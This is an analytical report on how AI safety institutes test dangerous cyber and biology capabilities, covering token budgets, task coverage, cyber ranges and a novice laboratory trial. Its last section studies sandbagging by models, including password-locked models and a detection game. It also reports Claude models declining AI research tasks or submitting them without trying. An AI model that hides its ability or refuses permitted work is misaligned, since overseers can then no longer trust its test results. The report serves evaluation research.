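In its July post, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens, which seems to contradict the first two rows. The figures differ because they start from different token budgets. Public tests of software skills often allow several million tokens, and most of the improvement comes below that level. The mathematics result is less reliable than it looks because it comes from twelve problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

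Counting any correct answer also overstates the models' ability. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points if they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points if they were not. An attacker who can run an exploit can see whether it works, so the higher figure is the better guide for hacking, and the lower one for questions whose answers nobody can check.

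McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that split the same budget. The ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and by about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models gained least, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An institute that repeats short runs many times may therefore underestimate new models more than it did old ones.

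The cyber security evidence comes from earlier AISI data on ten models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the cap. About 8% of the tasks were solved only in runs that used more than 10 million tokens, and some of those runs needed as many as 50 million. AISI also tested five models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because the range was too hard for it, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

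### The effect on time horizons

AISI also expresses cyber ability as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

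Older models gain less from the extra tokens, so a larger budget also makes progress look faster. AISI's earlier estimate, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. Among models released in the year before the July post, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts the doubling time for these models at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Governments that plan their defences around the slower trend will therefore have less time than they expect.

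The 14-hour figure should be treated with some caution. In an explanation quoted by METR, AISI said it had kept the small cap in an earlier analysis because models succeeded so often without it that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. A horizon is easiest to estimate when the model fails plenty of tasks in the suite, so if it fails few at 50 million tokens, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve AISI fitted. The direction of the change is much better established than its size. Progress is also uneven, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

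### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI has estimated how many more. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own CTFs, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The relationship is a power law,

*N* = *c* · *T*ᵃ

where *N* is the number of tokens, *T* the human time, *c* a constant, and *a* an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. With 0.85 it needs about 1.8 times as many.

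If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and the exponent is 0.85, a 20-hour task needs 2 million times 20 to the power 0.85, or about 25 million. With an exponent of 0.7 it would need 16 million, and with 1.0 it would need 40 million. On the original assumptions, the longest task that fits under a cap of 2.5 million tokens is about 80 minutes, and a cap of 10 million raises that to about six and a half hours. An agent that could complete a 20-hour attack would fail it under either cap, but would still get a full attempt at every short task.

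The Last Ones is similar to this invented example. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

The law is only a rough guide for individual tasks, which scatter widely around the trend. AISI summarises it as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one, but this is a steeper rise than its own exponents imply. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The fit also leaves out tasks that no agent solved. If agents failed some long tasks for lack of tokens, the long tasks left in the fit are those that need fewer tokens, and the true exponent could be higher.

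A large token bill may reflect large tasks rather than an inefficient model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates costs that rise because models take on work that would also cost more to give to a person from costs that rise because models use more computation relative to the human cost of the same work. The power law describes the first kind of increase. With an exponent below 1, the tokens needed per hour of human work fall slightly as tasks get longer. It would make sense for testers to set a higher cap for longer tasks, instead of giving a 20-hour attack the same allowance as a 20-minute one.

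### Where the curve levels off

More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and the models had no tools on HealthBench. Scores for written advice on biology or chemistry may level off too, although AISI has not published a budget study of either.

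A model whose score has stopped rising with a larger budget may still be able to do better. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the HealthBench budget among ten runs and counted the best one, the share of tasks above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. Part of this gain probably comes from grading errors. In a check of 271 grades, 17% were more than 0.2 too high and 18% were more than 0.2 too low, on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but the errors that are too high count for more when one good grade out of ten is enough.

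The rules of a test can also make the score level off as the token budget grows. To save tokens, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run once the agent had given essentially the same answer at least three times. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsolved runs, long before the tokens ran out. These repeated answers show that the agents were stuck, but a better scaffold might have helped them make further progress.

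Even agents with good feedback seem to slow down eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems as their budgets grow from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving throughout, but at the largest budgets the gains shrank until a longer run scaled no better than repeated fresh starts. Testers therefore can't assume that each doubling of the budget will keep adding the same number of points.

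### What attackers and institutes can pay

The inability argument should be tested at the token limit an attacker would set. In AISI's March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If each run has a 3% chance of success, fifty runs have a 78% chance of at least one success and cost $500 at the average price. Few criminals who expect to earn more than $500 from a break-in would stop at 2.5 million tokens.

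AISI describes a measure from Irregular called the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. In the example, each attempt costs $10 and 3% succeed, so the cost per success is about $333. The figure is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that can no longer succeed. AISI suggests that testers can use the lowest point to choose a budget. This works well for estimating what an attack costs but poorly for measuring what a model can do, because a state determined to break into one particular network will keep spending well past that point.

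Attackers will also get more tokens for their money as prices fall, so a token cap that is realistic for tests today may be too low in a year. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single call, and that testers run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. This would at least stop a developer from selling a higher setting than the one tested. But the maximum applies only to each call, and an agent can make hundreds of calls in one task. Nobody can enforce a maximum on an open-weight model either.

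Ten runs of each of the 71 CTFs, at $10 a run, cost an institute only $7,100 for one model, but comparing twelve prompts or scaffolds this way would cost about $85,000. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some leading evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that faster releases leave less time to run them. An institute with a few days to test a new model may have to choose between running a few tasks at a large budget and many at a small one.

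### How AISI tries to economise

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets". Under this approach, a low score counts as informative only once a larger budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. Testers have to go beyond that point to know they have reached it. All ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens, so the minimum for those tasks is so far known only to be higher than that.

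Testers could avoid much of the cost if they could reliably forecast scores from runs with smaller token budgets. The steep climbs in success rates that Jorgensen and colleagues describe make this harder for any single task, because an agent that needs 25 million tokens may show no success at 5 million. Forecasts for a whole suite look more promising, especially if testers know how long each task takes a person and can apply the power law. As of 26 October 2026, AISI had not announced a finished method for forecasting scores or setting minimum budgets in any title or summary on its blog.

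AISI has released optstop, a tool that reduces the number of repeated runs in a test. Testers normally fix this number in advance and use it for every task, even when the results are clear after three attempts. During a test, optstop estimates the range that probably contains the model's true score, for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It stops sampling when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

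The tool could stop just before a rare success, so AISI has made optstop require more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Simpler rules are riskier. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page in the manual for its testing software Inspect, gives the example of skipping the remaining attempts once a model has consistently failed a task. A model with a true success rate of 3% will fail all of its first five attempts 86% of the time.

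Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports that, in AISI's trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The trials used public benchmarks, such as the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and tested nine settings of an evaluation with 2,000 runs (200 items, each repeated ten times). Running 71 CTFs five times each takes only 355 runs, so there are fewer to cut, although each run saved is worth more. Optstop also doesn't change the token cap on each run. If every run ends at 2.5 million tokens, the tool can estimate the success rate at 2.5 million tokens precisely, but it provides no information about the rate at 50 million.

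### Measures that include spending

Many published scores come with too little information for a reader to place them on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including developers' own reports and public rankings, and found that 42 gave no token budget. They recommend that testers publish the curve, along with the rules on feedback and repeated answers.

However, a curve is harder than a single number for a minister to compare with a threshold. METR's note of July 2026 sets out several numbers that testers can take from the curve. The usual one is the score at a fixed computing budget, which works well when the curve flattens early. Another is the score at the plateau, if the curve has one. Testers can also report the slope, which would distinguish two models that both score 5% at 2 million tokens when only one goes on to reach 30%.

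METR also compares agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human labour costs very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. If an agent quickly reached a 4% improvement and then got stuck, its expenditure horizon would be about $10,000, because a person would do better with a larger budget. An agent that beats people at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon.

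For misuse, the most useful number in METR's list is probably the spending an agent needs to reach a fixed score. If a 40% success rate would cause concern, testers can find the budget at which the agent reaches it, convert that budget to money, and ask which attackers could afford it. METR argues that the amount should include every cost, such as the cost of running experiments. For an attack, that would include equipment and staff as well as tokens. If the agent stays below 40% at every budget tested, testers can report only that an attacker using the same setup would have to spend more than the largest of those budgets.

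## Coverage: whether the tasks stand for the ways harm could happen

The second premise of the inability argument is that the tasks cover the ways harm could happen. Coverage is how much of a threat model the tasks represent. A larger budget does not show how a model would perform on a task the testers never set.

Coverage can fail in three ways. Testers may have no task for a route to harm, which leaves a gap. They may have a task that is a poor proxy, meaning that a model's score on it poorly predicts how the model would do at the real thing. Or the test set may be saturated, meaning that the tasks are so easy, or so few of them are difficult, that every strong model scores near the top. A gap always makes a model look safer than it is, while a poor proxy can make it look safer or more dangerous. With a saturated test set, testers can still see from a model's high score that it is dangerous,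 but they can't tell how far its ability extends or whether the next model is more dangerous.

Gaps are the hardest coverage problem to find, because the scores don't reveal them and somebody has to think of the missing route. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their results on OpenAI's o1 a partial assessment, limited to specific domains. Judging by AISI's blog, in September 2026 it published its first test of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. A month later it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Restricting who may use such a tool does little good if an agent can write a copy. Agents in 2023 were probably too weak for either route to be worth testing, so a list of routes that was adequate then can have gaps now.

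Some gaps come from how testers set up tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by building on progress a different model had already made in the same system. A test that starts every agent on a fresh network would miss this. An English-only test also leaves out people who would use the model in another language.

### From a threat model in biology to its tests

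A novice who wants to use a model to make a dangerous virus has to understand the science, plan the work, get the genetic material and other supplies, do the laboratory work, and notice and correct mistakes. Testers replace these steps with tasks that are harmless and easier to score.

| What the novice must do | Test that stands for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the science | Written questions | A novice may not know what to ask |
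| Plan the work | Writing a protocol | A sound protocol may be too hard for a novice to follow |
| Design the DNA | An agent designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering | The agent works alone, so the test leaves out the novice |
| Correct mistakes | Troubleshooting questions | The question already describes the problem |
| Do the work by hand | A trial in a laboratory | The organisers supply the laboratory and materials |

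The written test results look alarming on their own. By late 2025, the best models AISI had tested scored up to 60% above the expert baseline on open-ended questions and almost 90% above it on troubleshooting. AISI also uses language models to score written protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scores by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory, which makes the protocol test a better proxy than the questions. But the check shows that a protocol can work, presumably when trained people follow it, and a novice may still fail with it.

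The format of a question can change what testers conclude. Models first beat experts at written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024. AISI also has troubleshooting questions that include pictures, such as a photograph of colonies in a petri dish, and are posed the way a novice would ask for help. No model beat the experts on those until mid-2025. Testers who used only the written questions would have concluded about a year too early that a model could replace an expert's advice at the laboratory bench.

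AISI would also have overestimated the models' ability if it had stopped the plasmid test halfway. Given general instructions, models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, but they struggled to complete the design. For instance, they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

Written tests can also understate the danger. Someone who uses a model for weeks can ask follow-up questions and try again after a failure, while most test questions allow only one attempt. None of the biology tests in AISI's 2025 report covers getting the supplies without attracting attention, which may be the hardest step for some attackers but easy for others.

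### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues in February 2026, reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

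The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the making of a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing particles of a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to models multiplying them by 2.6.

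The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the group with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, against 55.3% in the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result, so it deserves less weight. Models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube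 as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

The trial is itself an imperfect proxy. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did the steps as separate tasks and worked on a simplified version of the DNA assembly, all of which made success more likely than it would be for an attacker starting from nothing. But they couldn't study the subject at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and a determined attacker could do all of these. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result can't show that a model released in late 2026 is harmless.

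AISI's own laboratory studies suggest more danger. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for cell growing, the only task where enough people succeeded to check. AISI has published no figures for its finding, and success could have caused the heavier use, since people whose experiments are working have more to ask about.

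### Separate skills and whole attacks

Testers in cyber security can let an agent break into a real computer system that they own, so their proxy tasks usually resemble the real harm more closely than those in biology do. They still have to choose which parts of an attack to test. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compares existing benchmarks with the steps of an attack, from gathering information about the target to controlling its machines remotely. Some of the benchmarks did not test whether a model could generate and carry out an actual attack.

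An attacker may need only one kind of skill, while a test score often combines several. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's main set of short tasks, which includes cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacks on websites. An average over areas like these can hide a model's strength in the one area an attacker needs. A model that solves 90% of web tasks and 10% of cryptography tasks would have the same average as a model that solves half of each, but an attacker who can choose the target would use the first model to attack a website.

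Difficulty ratings have a similar weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tests the model on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and reports success rates of 63% on challenges rated easy, 30% on medium and 39% on hard. The difference between medium and hard may be due to chance. If it is real, testers who saw the model fail on medium challenges and skipped the hard ones would have underestimated it.

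Tests of single skills also don't measure whether a model can combine them. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well at writing code or analysing a network but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but they seem to overestimate it, because missing these failures makes a model look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single-skill challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on the longer scenarios.

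Long tasks can also mislead testers, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the part they care about. AISI built a cyber range called Cooling Tower around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed to complete the range in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was no evidence of how it would perform against industrial equipment. AISI also notes that progress through a range doesn't show whether an agent stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. Testing the stages separately, in addition to the full range, helps with both problems. AISI did this in 2025 for the first three of the nine flags in one of its ranges.

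### What ten failures rule out

Even a perfect proxy gives limited information if the model attempts it only a few times. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see only failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate they can't reject is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

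| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

AISI usually gives a model five or ten attempts at a task, so a model that fails them all could still have a success rate that would be very useful to an attacker.

The number of runs testers need depends on how often the attacker can try. To be 95% confident that an attacker who makes *k* independent attempts at the same task has less than an even chance of succeeding, testers need about 4.3 × *k* runs, all of which fail. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that is 432 runs. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, testers would spend about $37,000 to reach that confidence about an attacker who would spend $8,500.

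Spreading the runs over several tasks doesn't avoid this problem. Thirty tasks with ten failed runs each also make 300 failures, which show that the model's average success rate on those thirty tasks is below about 1%. But each task has had only ten runs. If the model tends to solve a task either every time or never, the repeats add almost no information, and the effective sample size is thirty. The model could then reliably solve up to about 10% of similar tasks.

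The weak point of this calculation is the word "similar". The bound holds for new tasks only if the testers picked their thirty at random from the same pool, and no such pool exists. Testers build the tasks they can think of, afford and grade. If a model fails three hundred tasks that involve attacking web servers, that puts no limit on how well it can attack phones.

### When every strong model passes

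Only six of the 96 tasks in AISI's set of short cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Six successes show that these models can do some very long tasks but leave their general reliability unclear. The bound for failures also applies to successes, so a model that solves six out of six tasks may have a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, below the 80% that AISI's time horizons require. METR also has few long tasks in its tests of software work. Only 5 of 228 take 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable.

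Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare because testers have to build them and then time people doing them. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of expert time. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks and relies on experts' estimates for most of its other tasks.

Public tests become too easy even faster. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it has an interest in saying this. It also used extra training and human expertise as well as the models. But RAND's researchers also concluded from their own tests that CTFs may be close to saturation.

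The hardest exploitation tasks need software flaws that are not in the model's training data. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. If the figures are right, the model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, although the recent ones may also be harder.

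Testers can keep rebuilding a set like this as researchers publish new flaws, or they can look for flaws that nobody has published. Unpublished flaws are expensive because criminals and intelligence agencies want them too, and brokers have offered more than $1 million for one way to break into a fully updated phone. A government institute that kept such a flaw secret for its tests would also leave everyone who uses the software exposed. A cheaper option is to have the model look for unknown flaws in real software, as Irregular does in FrontierCyber. A model can't easily exhaust such a test, but its failures are harder to interpret because there may have been no flaw to find. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved any of the challenges in the top "Elite" category.

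### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI began building its own cyber ranges because CTFs had become poor proxies. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that CTFs lack realism, are limited in complexity and include little of the monitoring that real defenders use.

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where the agent has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If two equally good models finished three of twenty runs between them, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The step counts are more informative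 because every run contributes to them.

This range had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but that the result did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

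AISI built its harder replacement, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. It simulates a company that does secret commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and software on each machine that looks for attacks. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, at second hand, that the NCSC's review found no complete way in. AISI told the agent only its goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

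AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved the range the first time it was used. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* with run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

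| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million tokens would have made many of its successful runs fail. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

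The Zero Energy range went from too hard to too easy within about two months of model releases. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones among the models in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never failed a completed run. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, so they can be compared only on time and cost.

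AISI acknowledges several ways in which the range is a poor proxy for a real company's network. The simulated company had no security team to notice the attack and respond. One of Windows' protections for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which a criminal using the public version would have to get round first.

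A misconfigured router had a larger effect. It let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for an attacker who is already inside, since a better scaffold or a bigger budget could only improve the results. But the runs are no evidence that the models could have got inside without the error. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

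How much the missing security team matters depends on the target. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The range may be harder to attack than ordinary firms, some of which have nobody watching for attacks, but it is probably too easy to represent a bank with staff on watch all night. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of public ranges, includes defences on the target machines. Models altered their attack code to get past some of these defences, but left warning signals that a defender could have acted on.

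### New tools and versions after release

A better scaffold raises a model's score on the tasks that testers already have. A new tool may also open a route to harm that they have no task for. If a model can only advise, a novice must still do the laboratory work. If someone connects the model to equipment that automates this work, the novice's lack of skill matters less, and both the written tests and the trial with 153 novices become worse proxies for the risk. Hong and colleagues say their results don't cover automated laboratory tools or newer systems that specialise in biology.

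Older models can also become more dangerous when people build better scaffolds for them. AISI compared the software engineering scores of models in a basic scaffold with those of the best agents from outside developers. In late 2024, the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the past, even the newest model in a basic scaffold had not matched the best agent of the previous generation. An institute that tests only new models in a basic scaffold could therefore report less ability than people can already get from an older model. The advantage of outside scaffolds had shrunk by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark was close to saturation.

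The model can also change while its name stays the same. After AISI published its April results, it received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few runs, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first version had never completed Cooling Tower.

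No institute can repeat every test after every change. A detailed threat model helps testers work out which steps a change affects, so they can test those again. For example, a tool that searches DNA databases affects the step of designing DNA but has little to do with hacking. Testers can only choose what to retest if they know about the change. The developer of a closed model can tell them about a tool it adds, but people who run an open-weight model can add their own tools without telling anyone.

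## When a model holds back or knows it is being tested

Better elicitation, larger budgets and wider coverage only help if the model performs as well as it can. The inability argument therefore also depends on its third premise, that the model behaves the same in the test as outside it. Sandbagging breaks this premise, whether the model underperforms of its own accord or because someone trained it to. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may also break it, depending on whether the model then behaves differently.

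### Refusal, inability and holding back

Suppose a model captures no flags in ten runs. If it refused, the transcripts will normally include a statement that it won't help. If it lacks the skill, they will show real attempts that fail. If it is sandbagging, they may look much the same, because a model that imitates a weaker one well will make the same kinds of mistakes.

The difference appears only when something brings out the hidden ability. Even then, a score that jumps after a new prompt or some training could come from an honest model that the testers had elicited badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats elicitation and detection as separate tasks. Elicitation recovers the ability, whatever the reason for the low score, while detection has to distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones.

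Refusals can be hard to recognise too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models research tasks inside a simulated AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often declined, usually giving a reason, such as that a model should not help to train itself. When they worked without a user, they often called the submission tool without attempting the task. An automatic scorer could easily record that as inability.

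Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test and still perform as well as it can. A model can also sandbag without recognising the test. If someone has trained it to do badly at hacking tasks, it may do badly at them whether or not it is being tested.

Sandbagging lowers capability scores, while cheating, described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, can raise them. A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly distorts tests of how it tends to behave. The model may behave well because the testers are watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated attack hurts nobody.

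### Models trained to hide an ability

To test a detection method, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. Since 2024 they have often used password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless a particular string appears in the prompt. The string contains no help with the task, so if the model does well when given it, the ability is still there. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on a few good examples recovers the locked ability effectively. Those researchers focused mostly on recovering the ability, and less on telling a locked model from an honest one.

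AISI's auditing game of December 2025, run with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested both. A red team of three or four people prepared five open-weight models, two of them password-locked. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which of five sets of tasks: reasoning, programming, CTFs, science questions and noughts and crosses. It could compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, to expose methods that flag any odd behaviour.

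To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was.

| Model | What it was | Confidence that it was sandbagging, first phase (no fine-tuning) | Second phase (fine-tuning possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on CTFs | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
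| Maple | Honest, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of the small comparison model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internals. It got one model out of five right, and reported that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. It misjudged Yew, which the red team had padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked like a larger model. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's failures suspicious. Testers who expect each new model to beat the last could make the same mistake. The percentages in the table are probably somewhat exaggerated because the rules rewarded extreme answers.

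In the second phase, the team had 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and checked how far the trained model's scores rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it had been holding back. The team had now classified two models correctly, but it ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or any model on the CTFs. When the researchers trained Oak on a CTF solution after the game, its CTF score rose by about 35 points.

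However, testers can't tell from a jump of that size how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so most of the 35 must have come from ordinary learning. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and at noughts and crosses most models could win nearly every game by copying the example, because the opponent always played the same way.

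The researchers examined ten methods in all, some of them only after the game, when they knew the answers:

- Reading transcripts, trying different prompts and coaxing a model to incriminate itself were unreliable. All three rely on the model's outputs alone.
- Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, pointed correctly to Cedar on many tasks. Harmless quirks also set them off, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them.
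- Adding random noise to a model's parameters sometimes improved its score where it was sandbagging, by 9% on average, but also by 4% where it wasn't.
- Breaking the internal activity down into separate features turned up some suspicious ones, and the researchers could not agree on how much this would have helped.
- Training on a different kind of task from the one being tested exposed Cedar but not Oak. Training the models to stop refusing exposed neither.

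Only training on the tested task brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune models this way even when they don't suspect sandbagging. This is enough for the inability argument, because testers need to know what the model can do but not why it held back. But fine-tuning depends on correct examples. A stronger model wrote them in the game, but a human expert would have to write them for the strongest model in existence. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no reference answer.

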